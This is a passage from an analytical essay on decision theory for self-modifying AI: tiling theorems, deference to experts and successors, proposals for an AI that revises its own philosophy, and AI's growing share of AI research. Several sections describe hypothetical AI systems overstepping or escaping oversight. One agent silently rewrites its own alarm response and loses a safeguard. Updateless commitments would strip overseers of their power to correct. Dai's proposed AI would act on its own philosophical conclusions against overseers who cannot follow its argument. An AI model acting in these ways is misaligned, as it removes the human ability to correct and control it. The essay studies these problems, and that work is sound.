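UDT 1.0 is more realistic because it leaves later choices until later, but it doesn't always approve of itself. If the button-presser has an extra option in the first round, to press green and rewire its second response to green, it will rewrite itself, because that option is worth $10 and pressing red is worth $4.50.

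The second theorem excludes such cases with an assumption called policy coordination. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in that policy, judged on its own, must look at least as good as the agent's action. The agent that presses red violates this assumption, because all-green is the better policy but pressing green, judged on its own, looks worse than pressing red.

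**Theorem 2.** If policy fairness and policy coordination both hold, a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers an action that rewrites its own policy.

1. Suppose that after some observation o, the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action m to every ordinary one. Then its policy π contains m.
2. By fairness, eff(π) is exactly as good as π.
3. By coordination, the action that eff(π) lists for o looks at least as good as m.
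4. That action is an ordinary one, which contradicts step 1.

The proof is short because it assumes most of its conclusion. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". They had wanted to see how an agent's way of deciding could justify that trust.

### Faith in joint argmax

Their third theorem replaces both assumptions with five narrower ones:

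- Limited self-modification: a rewrite changes exactly one entry in the table. It can't change its own entry or force a further rewrite.
- Fine-grained fairness: a rewrite is worth as much as its harmless lookalike would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway.
- Faith in joint argmax: take the best pair of actions for two observations. The agent expects at least as much from "my other self will do its half of the best pair, whatever that is" as from any particular response it could name now.
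- Action coordination: the agent is certain that its other self's half of the best pair is also what that self would choose alone.
- Knowledge of decision procedure: the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know which actions result.

**Theorem 3.** Under these five assumptions, UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

Suppose the agent considers a rewrite that forces the response b at another observation. By fine-grained fairness, the rewrite is worth what its lookalike would be worth if the agent were going to do b there anyway. That can't exceed the value of the best pair of actions. By faith in joint argmax, the best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary action now, supposing that the other self does its half of the pair. By the last two assumptions, the agent already knows that its other self will do this, so supposing it doesn't change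 the value of the ordinary action. The rewrite is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action.

This is closer to real trust. Knowing how its other self will decide is enough for the agent to leave that self alone, even though it doesn't know what that self will do.

The doubtful step is faith in joint argmax, an assumption that excludes the agent's suspicion that its later calculation will contain a mistake. With that suspicion, an agent might expect only $70 from the later calculation, and so would hard-code a response worth $80 instead. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

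They also admit that the limits on self-modification are severe. They expect that someone can relax these limits, but not completely, because an agent that learns from experience would never see all the consequences of a permanent change to itself, so it can't find out how good the change is. The proof also needs an agent that can form expectations about its own expectations. The reflective probabilities of Christiano and colleagues would allow that, but no program can compute them.

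An undated follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent misjudge its other self's choice by up to some amount ε. No rewrite can then look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. The follow-up also argues that, under further conditions, the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. But the average can shrink to zero even if large errors keep recurring, for instance in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so this result gives little assurance if one bad round is enough for a permanent change.

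### Ties

Under all three theorems, the agent doesn't *strictly* prefer to change itself. It may be indifferent, and the theorems don't determine what an indifferent agent does. Theorem 1 guarantees ties, because every self-modifying policy is exactly as good as its effective policy.

Many ties are harmless. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* mentions rewrites that save computing time and leave behaviour essentially the same, which people would usually welcome.

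Other ties involve real differences in behaviour. Suppose the flood warner assigns zero probability to the dam cracking, and someone has installed an alarm that sounds only if it cracks. The agent's response to the alarm doesn't affect its expected utility, so changing that response from "evacuate the town" to "do nothing" produces a tie. An AI could lose its safeguards this way against events it considers impossible, which are the ones where people would most want a safeguard.

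A rule to keep the current design whenever two options tie would prevent this kind of drift. Under this rule, the agent would also keep the rule itself, since dropping it would gain nothing. But the rule only helps with exact ties, and a real agent's estimates are rough. If the agent's error is larger than the difference between two successors, it may pick the worse one.

Such losses can add up. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) models an agent that chooses, at every step, both what to do in the world and which policy to follow at the next step. If the agent always chose a next policy that performed 1% worse than its current one, its policy after a hundred steps would perform about 37% as well as the first. Perfect foresight would prevent this, and theorems about stable agents tend to assume something close to it. *AGI Safety Literature Review*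 (2018) lists three assumptions behind the 2016 result on self-modifying agents, including that the agent can predict how a change to itself will affect its future policy.

### A bad prior approves of itself

Every expectation in the theorems uses the agent's own prior, and the proofs don't require that prior to be a good one. Theorem 1 therefore holds even for the dogmatic agent that expects disaster if it ever opens the spillway. The theorems also don't establish that the agent would let people repair its prior. Demski and colleagues treat an AI's willingness to let people modify it as a separate kind of trust.

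A UDT agent never replaces its prior with an updated one, even after seeing evidence. Demski and colleagues use a variant of counterfactual mugging to show when this matters. Omega still asks for $10 after heads, and after tails still rewards agents that would have paid. But the coin now has an unknown bias. The agent starts out treating every bias as equally likely, and it first watches some demonstration tosses.

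The agent's behaviour depends on how Omega decides about the $100. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw, UDT 1.1 learns from those tosses. It pays if its estimate of the chance of heads is below 10/11 and refuses if the estimate is higher. After nine heads in nine tosses, the estimate is exactly 10/11, and a tenth head makes the agent refuse. If Omega instead considers how likely the agent is to pay across all the tosses it might have seen, the agent pays after any number of heads, as if the coin were fair.

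Evidence changes what an updateless agent does, except where its choice also affects what it gets in situations that the evidence has ruled out. In those cases the agent still acts on its original prior.

Defenders of UDT reply that ordinary Bayesians have the same trouble. A participant in the discussion *in defense of open minded udt* imagines an agent with a high prior that a God who otherwise never intervenes will reward it after death for not eating apples. It will avoid apples all its life, and nothing it observes will change its mind. The discussion also includes the remark that an agent "has no choice but to trust its own prior". That seems true of the agent, but its builders can choose whether to trust that prior. Open-minded updatelessness, which Demski presents as a way to align an agent with an unknown prior, tries to make use of that choice.

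### Reflective oracles and logical induction

The theorems describe an agent that can calculate any expectation, including those about its own choices. Researchers at MIRI have tried two ways of explaining how an agent could reason about itself at all.

The first is the reflective oracle, developed by Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein. It is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. A program could look up its own output and do the opposite, which would make any fixed answer wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by answering at random in such cases, so that the program does each thing half the time and both answers are equally good. A Bayesian agent with such an oracle can hold beliefs about itself and similar agents.

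Demski explains in *Seeking Collaborators* why this doesn't settle the matter. The oracle lets a program foresee the result of any computation, which no real machine can do. It also removes the difficulty of trust, because it's easy to trust a successor if you can foresee everything it will do.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is meant for agents that can't finish every calculation. The usual argument for obeying the laws of probability is that a bookmaker could otherwise sell you a set of bets on which you are certain to lose. But the argument assumes that you and the bookmaker know exactly the same things, which becomes unclear when some consequences of what you know take years to work out. Logical induction therefore requires only that the agent can't be exploited by strategies that are simple to describe and quick to run.

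Agents that meet this standard come to trust their later selves, at least approximately and in the long run. If such an agent supposes that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 70%, it will give that statement roughly 70% or more now. It can do this without knowing the result of the later calculation, which is the kind of trust the Vingean principle requires.

This is hard to combine with UDT, however, because a UDT agent acts on its earliest beliefs. A logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, since it has done little computation by then. Demski and colleagues call this prior "terrible". They would like the agent to treat the results of its own calculations like the demonstration tosses, and act as if it had updated on them whenever that benefits it.

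But it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking. Demski and colleagues suggest using the agent's entire list of beliefs. But a sentence that states the whole list is far longer than any sentence on the list, so the agent has no sensible probability for it. Sam Eisenstat has proposed extra rules for these long sentences, under which every change of mind becomes an ordinary Bayesian update. Demski and colleagues consider the proposal incomplete, and only conjecture that it would lead to a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 under some further conditions.

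### Later work on tiling

The 2025 theorems treat self-modification as a special class of action whose effects are certain. Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, removes this class and assumes that the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its own computation. This fits real machines better, since a controller that opens the wrong gate could flood its own server room. Demski regards the paper as an incremental improvement.

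In January 2026, he wrote that most of his hope for the year came from Eisenstat's work on "condensation", a theory of concepts. He hopes it will help define ideas such as agency and corrigibility so that the definitions still work when an agent's concepts change. The same problem arises when an AI designs its successor, because a goal stated in the designer's concepts may have no clear meaning in the successor's. In another 2026 post, he was still trying to narrow his ideas for the next tiling theorem to an achievable step.

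Progress on tiling may be slow partly because so few people work on it. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski wrote that he knew of nobody else still working on it. He also expected that the theorems would need much more work before they yielded advice that wasn't obvious.

### Deferring to an expert who has doubts

Theorem 3 describes an agent with almost no doubts about its own judgement, but people rely on advisers who have many. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) sets out when it is reasonable to base decisions on someone else's probabilities instead of your own. The "expert" in this theory is meant to be a human adviser, evidence or objective chances, but it can be anything that has probabilities, including an AI's successor or the AI itself at a later time.

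The traditional rule, called Reflection, is to adopt an expert's opinions on the supposition that the expert holds them. It fails if the expert is modest, meaning less than certain that its opinions are the ones to follow. Suppose a successor is 90% sure that it has interpreted the dam's sensors correctly. On the supposition that this interpretation is correct, the designer is 100% sure of it. But Reflection requires the designer to adopt all the successor's opinions, including the 90%. The designer can't be both 100% and 90% sure, so under Reflection it could defer only to a successor that had no doubts about itself.

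Under New Reflection, a popular repair, you adopt the opinions the expert would hold after learning that its opinions were the right ones. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too weak. Suppose the designer thinks the dam is equally likely to be cracked or sound. If it is sound, the successor will be 80% confident that it is cracked, and if it is cracked, 80% confident that it is sound. New Reflection permits deference here because the successor, once told that its own opinions were the right ones, could work out whether the dam is cracked. But without being told, the successor always bets on the wrong side, so the designer is certain to lose an even $1 bet if the successor chooses, and would expect to break even by choosing for itself.

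Under their own proposal, Value, you defer to an expert if, for any decision you might face, you expect the expert's choice to do at least as well as any option you could pick yourself. Suppose that if the dam is sound, the successor will be 90% confident that it's sound, and if the dam is cracked, the successor will be 80% confident that it's cracked. The successor is never certain, so it is modest. In either case its confidence is closer to the truth than the designer's 50%, so the designer should let it decide.

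Dorst and colleagues prove that Value is equivalent to a condition called Total Trust. Under Total Trust, whenever you suppose that the expert's estimate of a quantity is at least some threshold, your own estimate should be at least that threshold too. A logical inductor's trust in its later self has much the same form, but it concerns the probability of a statement, while Total Trust covers every quantity you can estimate.

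A designer that checks a successor's forecasts one event at a time could approve it and still expect to lose by letting it choose. Dorst and colleagues found an example with three possible worlds where you meet the condition for the probability of every proposition and still shouldn't hand over your decisions. A bet in this example pays 29 in one world and loses 3 or 13 in the others. The expert will expect to gain from it whichever world is actual, but you expect to lose 0.26. Before letting a successor choose, the designer has to expect the successor's estimates to be better under every reasonable measure of accuracy, not just the Brier score.

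Total Trust also resembles tiling in one respect. If you defer to an expert in this sense, every version of the expert you consider possible also defers to the expert's opinions, whatever they turn out to be. An agent can therefore doubt its own judgement without wanting to replace it, which faith in joint argmax doesn't obviously allow. Dorst and colleagues also describe local deference, where you rely on a weather forecaster about tomorrow's rain but not about whether to throw out old bananas. A designer might similarly let a successor run the floodgates but not design the next AI.

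This is an incomplete rule of self-trust. It assumes that the expert acts on your utilities, and the proofs cover only finitely many possible worlds. It also assumes that an option's payoff in each world is fixed, however the choice is made. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff depends on a forecast of the choice, so the rule can't help a designer decide which decision theory its successor should have.

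It also doesn't help with a bad prior. Suppose the flood warner's designer puts the chance of a cracked dam at one in a billion and considers a successor that will never put it below one in a thousand, whatever the sensors show. Under Total Trust, the designer could defer to an estimate it knows will be at least one in a thousand only if its own estimate were already that high, so it rejects the successor. It wouldn't have this objection to a successor that reached one in a thousand only after readings that would have raised the designer's own estimate that high.

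## Three proposals for leaving a successor's philosophy open

People could try to keep a designer's philosophical mistakes from passing down a line of AIs by working out the right prior, decision theory and self-trust rule first and building them in. Or they could build an AI that starts with imperfect settings and can still change them. Researchers have suggested three ways to build such an AI. It could defer to people, do the philosophy itself, or commit to whatever a wiser version of itself would have chosen.

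### Finding the right settings first

The case for building in the right settings starts from reflective stability. If an AI will keep whatever decision theory it begins with, its makers should choose a good one. Paul Christiano doubts that this approach is necessary, but he gives two further arguments for it. The first is that researchers have already stumbled on some surprising ways for an AI's reasoning to go wrong, such as blackmail by distant superintelligences, and may run into more unless they understand decision-making well. The second is that if nobody understands how good decision-making works, AIs with opaque reasoning will tend to outperform AIs whose reasoning people can follow.

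The obvious difficulty is time. Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969. Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, adds that nobody could tell when the work was finished. There is no formal definition of a flaw in a decision theory, and any proposed definition might itself be flawed. Researchers can search a theory for flaws, but they can never rule out that one remains. An engineer who settled on EDT in 2008, for example, could not have tested it on counterfactual mugging, which Nesov published the following year.

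### Deferring to people

In his comment on Yudkowsky's Arbital article, Christiano suggested that an AI could treat its first settings as temporary and aim to adopt the ones humans would endorse on reflection. An AI that acts on human values probably has to defer to human judgement about those values anyway, and Christiano thought the same techniques should work for priors and decision theories.

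Suppose the designer of the flood warner asked which prior the engineer would choose if she understood the options. It could then install her choice, even though it considered a cracked dam almost impossible. If it instead asked which successor does best according to its own probabilities, it would be led back to its own prior.

In a post on Arbital, Christiano uses the term "act-based agents" for AIs that try to satisfy their users' short-term wishes instead of pursuing a distant goal. One kind takes the action its user would most approve of, another the action she would tell it to take, and a third the action she would prefer.

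His main argument for them is that they can tolerate errors. An AI needs only a vague understanding of people to guess that its user would not approve of an action that kills her. Even an inaccurate model of her wishes would lead the AI to ask her what to do and not to manipulate her, and her answers would gradually correct the model. Christiano pictures the right behaviour as surrounded by a huge crater of "good enough" behaviours, which all eventually lead to the same place.

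Such an AI has only as much foresight as its user. Christiano thinks this is partly why it is safe, but it also means the user has to keep up with it. He thinks she could do so with the help of other AIs, and that it would be fine if she needed a few days to assess a decision the AI made in seconds. He intended the arrangement to last, at most, until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable.

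### The builder who had never heard of Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky replied that if the AI is supposed to predict human judgement, deference may only move the unsolved questions into whatever part of the AI models the humans.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a builder who has never heard of Pascal's mugging. The prior and utility function he chose work well in training, but his AI falls for such a mugging once it is powerful.

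Now suppose the same builder makes a deferential AI, which learns to predict which actions people approve of after much reflection. He doesn't write down a prior or a utility function. Yudkowsky worries that the AI would find a compact rule, roughly "choose the action with the greatest expected total benefit", that predicts nearly all of these approvals correctly. It would then fail on the same offer as before, but this time nobody could find the fault by reading the code.

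The training examples might not be able to prevent this. If none of 10,000 example decisions depends on a probability below one in a million, the rule "maximise expected benefit" fits all of them, and so does "maximise expected benefit, but ignore anything less likely than one in a million". An AI that prefers simple rules will learn the first and fall for the mugger. The second rule would protect it from the mugger but make it ignore the crack in the dam.

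Christiano was not impressed by this objection. He considered a version in which the AI kills its users because its faulty model of people predicts that they would endorse this. The prediction is obviously wrong to a human, so he asked how hard it would be for an AI to notice the mistake, or at least to notice that it was unsure. He wondered how much easier this is for humans because they are predicting other humans, but he still thought an AI could do it fairly easily.

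His answer works better for death than for Pascal's mugging. Almost everyone objects to dying, so almost any model of a person would get that right. But people disagree about how to weigh tiny probabilities of huge benefits, and a builder who has never thought about it has no settled opinion for the AI to predict. The AI would have to work out what he would conclude after reflection, which requires some philosophy.

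Ryan Carey raised a different objection in the comments on Christiano's post. If an AI chooses at random among the sorts of things a person might do, an action similar to the good ones will probably be good too. But an AI that searches for the action with the highest predicted approval will tend to pick one whose approval it has overestimated. If the AI vastly overestimates approval for one action in a million, a random choice will pick that action about once in a million decisions, whereas a thorough search will pick it every time.

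Yudkowsky and Christiano also had different safeguards in mind. Yudkowsky worried about failures that could kill people before they had time to notice a wrong prediction, and he thought Christiano was assuming that some mature system for correcting the AI would catch such failures. He also suspected that Christiano was picturing a superintelligence that predicts people extremely well, while Yudkowsky was picturing something weaker. Christiano replied that he wasn't imagining superintelligences and felt just as good about applying his proposal to existing machine learning systems.

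### How long the questions can wait

Deference makes most sense if people have plenty of time to reflect before their answers matter. Christiano's best guess, which he called pretty wild, was that humanity could do the equivalent of many centuries of thinking by today's population before it needed to get any of these questions right. He also argued that these questions have little to do with AI in particular, since people might get them wrong with or without a deferential AI. He considered the problem of controlling AI more urgent.

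Dai was more worried, and suggested that philosophical errors may already have done great harm. For example, governments built large nuclear arsenals without sufficient safeguards, perhaps partly because they had the wrong view of how much to care about distant strangers and future people. Christiano thought better philosophy would have reduced the nuclear danger only slightly, and much less than greater peace and stability would have.

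Dai also worried that an AI that depends on human approval might be slower or less inventive than one that doesn't, and could lose out to it even if the dependent AI were perfectly safe. Christiano answered that an AI trained on human approval need not be at a serious disadvantage, and that human oversight might add less than 1% to its costs.

Christiano measured the available time by how much thinking gets done, and noted that decisions that sound distant, such as those about expanding into space, might not be far off in calendar time. If AIs did most of the thinking, they could do centuries of it in a few years, but the people they deferred to would still have to read the results at human speed.

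### An AI that does its own philosophy

Dai himself proposes an AI that can correct its philosophical errors by itself, as people sometimes do. It would have to be good at philosophical reasoning and motivated to follow the conclusions. When it considered a new decision theory for itself or a successor, it would weigh the arguments for that theory instead of asking what its current theory recommends.

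A CDT agent that uses CDT to judge successors will design one that treats forecasts based on old scans differently from forecasts based on new code. CDT gives the agent no reason to object to the date that divides them. An AI that could do philosophy, however, might notice that the two kinds of forecast can be equally accurate, decide that the date is arbitrary, and count this against CDT.

Dai compares his approach to factoring a large number, where it is much easier to search for a good algorithm than for the factors directly. A good way of doing philosophy could similarly help with decision theory, priors and questions that nobody has thought of yet. In *On the purposes of decision theory research*, he argues that if people build superintelligent AI, they will need it to do philosophy for them, because philosophical progress would otherwise fall disastrously behind other kinds of progress.

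He also conjectures that the correct way of doing philosophy has a bigger "basin of attraction" than the correct decision theory, meaning that an AI could reach it from a wider range of starting points. An AI with a somewhat mistaken philosophical method might be able to use that method to find its mistakes and arrive at the correct one. If it began with a somewhat mistaken decision theory instead, it would be more likely to end up with another mistaken one, as a CDT agent does.

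Dai's evidence comes from people. It seems clear to him that humans don't already use a decision theory that would lead them to the correct one, but he finds it plausible that their way of doing philosophy would lead them to the correct way of doing it.

This is fairly weak evidence, and Dai presents the conjecture as a guess. Nobody knows which decision theory is correct, so nobody can check whether people are getting closer to it, and defenders and critics of CDT still disagree after decades of argument. Humans also resemble one another, so even if they were all converging on the right answer, an AI that started out reasoning less like them might not. But an AI that learned to reason from human writing might start out fairly close to them.

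### Whether anyone could build it

A reader asked Dai how to specify "doing philosophy" firmly enough that people could trust the process after losing control of the AI. Dai answered that researchers are very far from understanding philosophy well enough to do that.

Dai distinguishes two kinds of design. In a white-box design, researchers understand philosophy well enough to write it down as an algorithm. In a black-box design, the AI uses the minds of human philosophers to solve philosophical problems, so its builders don't need to understand what philosophy is. For example, it might predict what people would conclude if they had vast time and resources. Dai describes such methods as passing the buck to simulated humans.

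An intermediate option is for an AI to learn from examples of human philosophical reasoning. Dai thinks people may have to settle for this if they are short of time, but he calls it a long shot.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, made a related proposal in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* in January 2026. He argues that AIs need philosophy to extend concepts such as honesty, harm and manipulation to situations unlike any they have met. He expects advanced AIs to become capable of philosophy more or less by default, but argues that they must also be disposed to do it in a human-like way, meaning the way people would endorse on reflection.

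Unlike Dai, Carlsmith doesn't rely on there being a correct way of doing philosophy. He allows that what people would endorse may depend on contingent facts about them. If so, there may be several basins, and a very careful AI with an alien starting point could settle in the wrong one without reasoning incorrectly. Its makers would have to ensure that it started in the human one.

It would also be hard to test whether an AI was good at philosophy. An engineer can compare a flood forecast with what the river does, but she has no similar check on a theory of what makes a prior reasonable. *Clarifying ‘wisdom’* (DiGiovanni, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary conversation between two copies of an extremely capable AI. One copy defends its principles for forming beliefs by saying they have earned good Brier scores in many settings. The other asks why that is a reason to trust them in a completely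 new setting. The first suggests asking more copies of themselves. Eventually they decide to look up what their developers thought in 2030 and "idealise" those views, but they don't know what idealising them would mean.

### Committing to what a wiser self would have wanted

Some decisions might have to be made before either people or AIs finish their philosophy. In a game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel wins, so each driver wants to commit before the other does. AIs that can predict one another may have a similar reason to commit early, before they have thought of everything that matters.

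In *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), Macé, Clifton and Kollin asked what a committed AI should do when it thinks of a possibility it had never considered. An agent that learns how a coin landed can use Bayes' rule, because it has already assigned probabilities to heads and tails. But an agent that has never conceived of a cracked dam has assigned that possibility no probability, not even zero, so it has no prior to update.

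A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and sticks to its commitment. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had known about the possibility, and switches to the plan that looks best under that prior.

Macé and colleagues explain this with a game of Chicken between Alice and a driver who can predict her perfectly. A normal driver swerves if he foresees that Alice will keep going whatever he does, but he keeps going if he foresees that she would swerve if he did. A crazy driver always keeps going. The table shows how Alice does with each of two plans.

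| Alice's plan | Against a normal driver | Against a crazy driver | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep going | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Swerve if he keeps going | −1 | −1 | −1 |

It hasn't occurred to Alice that the other driver could be crazy, so she plans to keep going and expects him to swerve. She thinks of this possibility only when he keeps going. If she is closed-minded, she keeps going too, and they crash.

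If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given to a crazy driver at the outset. The plan to keep going was worth −10 times that probability, and the plan to swerve was worth −1, so she swerves if her answer is above 10%. If her answer is 50%, for example, the plan to keep going was worth −5.

Alice is still updateless in one important way. The other driver's move made her think of crazy drivers, but she doesn't count it as evidence that he is one. She uses the probability she thinks she should have started with. In counterfactual mugging, she would still pay after the coin landed heads.

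A normal driver can exploit this. He can foresee that if he keeps going, Alice will think of crazy drivers and swerve. So he keeps going, and Alice gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent whose awareness can grow cannot always both follow the plan that looks best from the start and avoid this kind of exploitation.

They think following the best plan matters more, since a closed-minded Alice would crash into every crazy driver she met. But an open-minded AI could be easy to exploit. A rival might not have to risk a crash if it could just mention a frightening possibility and let the AI decide to give way.

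An open-minded agent may also have reasons to close its mind. Macé and colleagues think it would want to do so only if open-mindedness took more computing power, it expected to acquire beliefs or preferences it doesn't currently endorse, or others would treat it differently. For example, other agents may find a closed-minded agent easier to simulate, which would make its commitments more effective. A designer with such a reason could build a closed-minded successor, and later AIs in the line might then never reconsider.

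It is also unclear how the agent should choose its new prior. A popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities the agent had already considered. Suppose a flood warner thinks the next flood is twice as likely to come from rain as from melting snow, and then considers for the first time that there might be a dam in the mountains. The rule would keep the ratio at two to one. But a dam might hold back the meltwater, which seems like a good reason to change the ratio. Critics of the rule have argued more generally that a new possibility can bear on how likely the old ones are.

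### Learning which prior is right

Demski argues in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that agents should be able to revise their priors for more reasons than having left something out, as Alice had. Demski is concerned that a UDT agent may have put too much into its prior.

An agent needs a broad prior to learn about the world, and a broad prior will include some very strange possibilities. Demski imagines an agent that starts out assigning a 50% chance to being in "Lizard World", where lizards greatly reward agents whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings. The agent then finds itself on Earth, where Omega asks it for money. UDT was supposed to make agents pay in this puzzle, but this agent refuses even though it knows it isn't in Lizard World, because a policy of refusing would have earned so much there.

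Demski then supposes that researchers want an AI to use UDT with the human prior, and that they have narrowed that prior down to two candidates. They can't tell which is right, but the AI will be able to. If it started with even odds and never updated them, it would keep compromising between the two even after it knew the answer. That might be a catastrophe by the standards of the right prior. Demski concludes that the AI should update on which prior is right, even if it remains updateless about things like coin tosses.

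This suggests a way around the argument that a Bayesian designer always wants a successor with its own prior. That argument works when the designer can write out the alternatives in full and score them. But even without knowing what Bob believes, Alice can think his beliefs are more accurate than hers, perhaps because he has more information. Similarly, a designer might prefer a successor that uses whatever prior people would endorse after reflection, if it expected that prior to be better than its own. A designer with a dogmatic prior might not expect this.

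In Demski's post, an imaginary critic objects that any agent that updates has an incentive to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replied that he knew of no theorem showing that UDT agents would keep their own design. In 2025 he and his colleagues proved some under strong assumptions, which weakens this reply. He also replied that a UDT agent with a broad prior would probably rewrite itself anyway, since it could see the same problem with learning that he does. The theorems don't clearly refute this, because an agent with such a prior may not meet their conditions.

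Demski hasn't settled exactly what an agent should update on. One option is to have it eventually update on every fact it learns. Suppose Omega tosses a coin once and then comes back every week to ask for another $100 because of that same toss. A standard UDT agent pays forever. An agent that eventually updates on everything stops at some point, so it would have received less from Omega if the coin had landed the other way.

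Another option treats the agent's policy as a bargain between its hypotheses. The hypothesis that the agent is in Lizard World would then get some influence, but perhaps not enough to determine everything the agent does on Earth. Demski calls this idea hand-wavy.

### A careless definition of "wiser"

DiGiovanni proposes letting the agent make any revision that a "maximally wise" version of itself would endorse. These revisions include changes in how the agent thinks as well as new hypotheses. The agent therefore needs a definition of "maximally wise", and DiGiovanni gives an example of how this can go wrong.

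Suppose an AI commits itself to do whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the beginning. To make the commitment precise, it defines this wise version as having its current hypotheses, its current principles for choosing priors and its current ontology, meaning its view of what kinds of things exist. Later, the AI comes to reject part of Bayesian epistemology and stops thinking in terms of priors. But the wise version, as the AI defined it, still thinks in those terms, so the AI has committed itself to Bayesianism without meaning to.

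This could change what the AI does. For example, the AI might conclude that the evidence supports no single probability that insects can suffer, only a range from 1% to 60%, and so might want to avoid spraying a field until it knows more. The wise version would choose one number, perhaps 5%, calculate that spraying is worthwhile, and tell the AI to go ahead.

The AI could leave "wise" undefined, but then its commitment would give little guidance, and other agents could not rely on it. DiGiovanni asks what minimum specification would be good enough to lock in, and how anyone could tell. The answer may depend on possibilities nobody has thought of yet. An AI under pressure from competitors might also have to commit before it found a good specification.

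### The first AIs trusted with philosophy

DiGiovanni calls questions like these "wisdom concepts". They affect what counts as a catastrophic mistake, but people can't clearly verify which view of them is correct. Examples include decision theory and the standards for judging philosophical arguments. An AI that wants to avoid catastrophic mistakes can't simply wait for evidence, because its view of these concepts helps determine what it would count as a mistake.

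People may hope to leave all of this to later, much more capable AIs. DiGiovanni argues that they can't leave quite all of it, because the first AIs that people trust with philosophy will already have some attitudes towards these concepts. Those AIs will use their attitudes to judge arguments, and this will eventually shape what their successors decide. If the initial attitudes are bad, the successors' decisions could be bad too.

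An AI's good behaviour in other areas might not show that its initial attitudes are good. It might not want to take power from humans, and might excel at tasks with answers that people can check, but still have views about priors that people would reject on reflection. DiGiovanni regards it as an open question how far good behaviour in those areas carries over to views about priors.

Asking a large number of human minds, perhaps running on computers, might be safer than relying on AIs. But DiGiovanni points out that chance could determine which humans end up with this role. Competition could also favour some philosophical views for reasons unrelated to their merit.

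How much the first attitudes matter depends a lot on whether Dai is right about the basin of attraction. If it is wide, the first AIs can begin with quite poor views and their successors will still improve on them. If it is narrow, researchers still have to find the right settings first, although they may need only a good enough method rather than a complete theory. DiGiovanni leaves open how much of this work people should do in advance.

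### Conflicts and combinations

The proposals conflict when an AI and its overseers disagree. Suppose an AI argues carefully that its overseers have the wrong decision theory, and they can't follow the argument. Dai's AI would act on its conclusion. In Christiano's scheme, the AI only takes actions if people can understand how those actions help them. This protects people from persuasive but wrong arguments, but they also lose the benefit of correct arguments they can't follow.

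Deference also fits badly with commitment. An updateless AI may resist blackmail by committing never to give in. If its overseers can cancel the commitment, a blackmailer who knows this can threaten them instead. If they can't, they have given up some of their power to correct the AI, possibly early on, when they and the AI understood the least.

An AI that can always change its mind in response to a good argument has a similar problem with commitments. Its partners can't be sure it will keep its promises, and its rivals have a reason to look for arguments that would make it break them.

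Some of the proposals can also be combined. Demski's AI, which finds out which prior people endorse and then uses UDT, combines deference with commitment. A black-box design defers to people about how to do philosophy and then does the philosophy itself. Christiano's arrangement could serve as a first stage, in which people decide whether to rely on an AI's philosophical reasoning. At that stage, an AI could propose changes to its own decision theory and explain the arguments for them, and people would decide whether to accept them. It could also make only a few narrow commitments, and let its overseers review its definition of "wiser" before making any.

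Any such combination still has to start with some idea of what good reflection is. A deferential AI needs one to predict what people would endorse on reflection, a philosophical AI needs one to judge arguments, and a committed AI needs one to define its wiser self. The proposals also work only if someone recognises that there is a philosophical question to answer. In the flood warner's case, the designer dropped unlikely hypotheses to make the program faster. Even if the designer had been willing to defer to the engineer about priors, it might not have asked her, because it thought it was deciding about speed.

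## Language models that help to make the next language models

Language models now make many technical decisions as they help build their successors, so they could settle philosophical questions by accident, as the flood warner's designer did.

### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic tracks its use of AI on a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises, and Anthropic says that AI "leads" this work. Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90%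 of the work was at AL3 or above. None was at AL5, where Claude would also have to find the problem and put the solution into use.

Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define "contribution" or give the share of the code that went into use without human changes.

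Writing more code doesn't speed up research by the same factor. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the evaluation group METR, estimated from this that a researcher got at least a bit more than twice as much done. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier (Diario Popular, *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*). METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, which Anthropic's researchers still used mainly as an assistant.

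OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), it already has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People also had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours.

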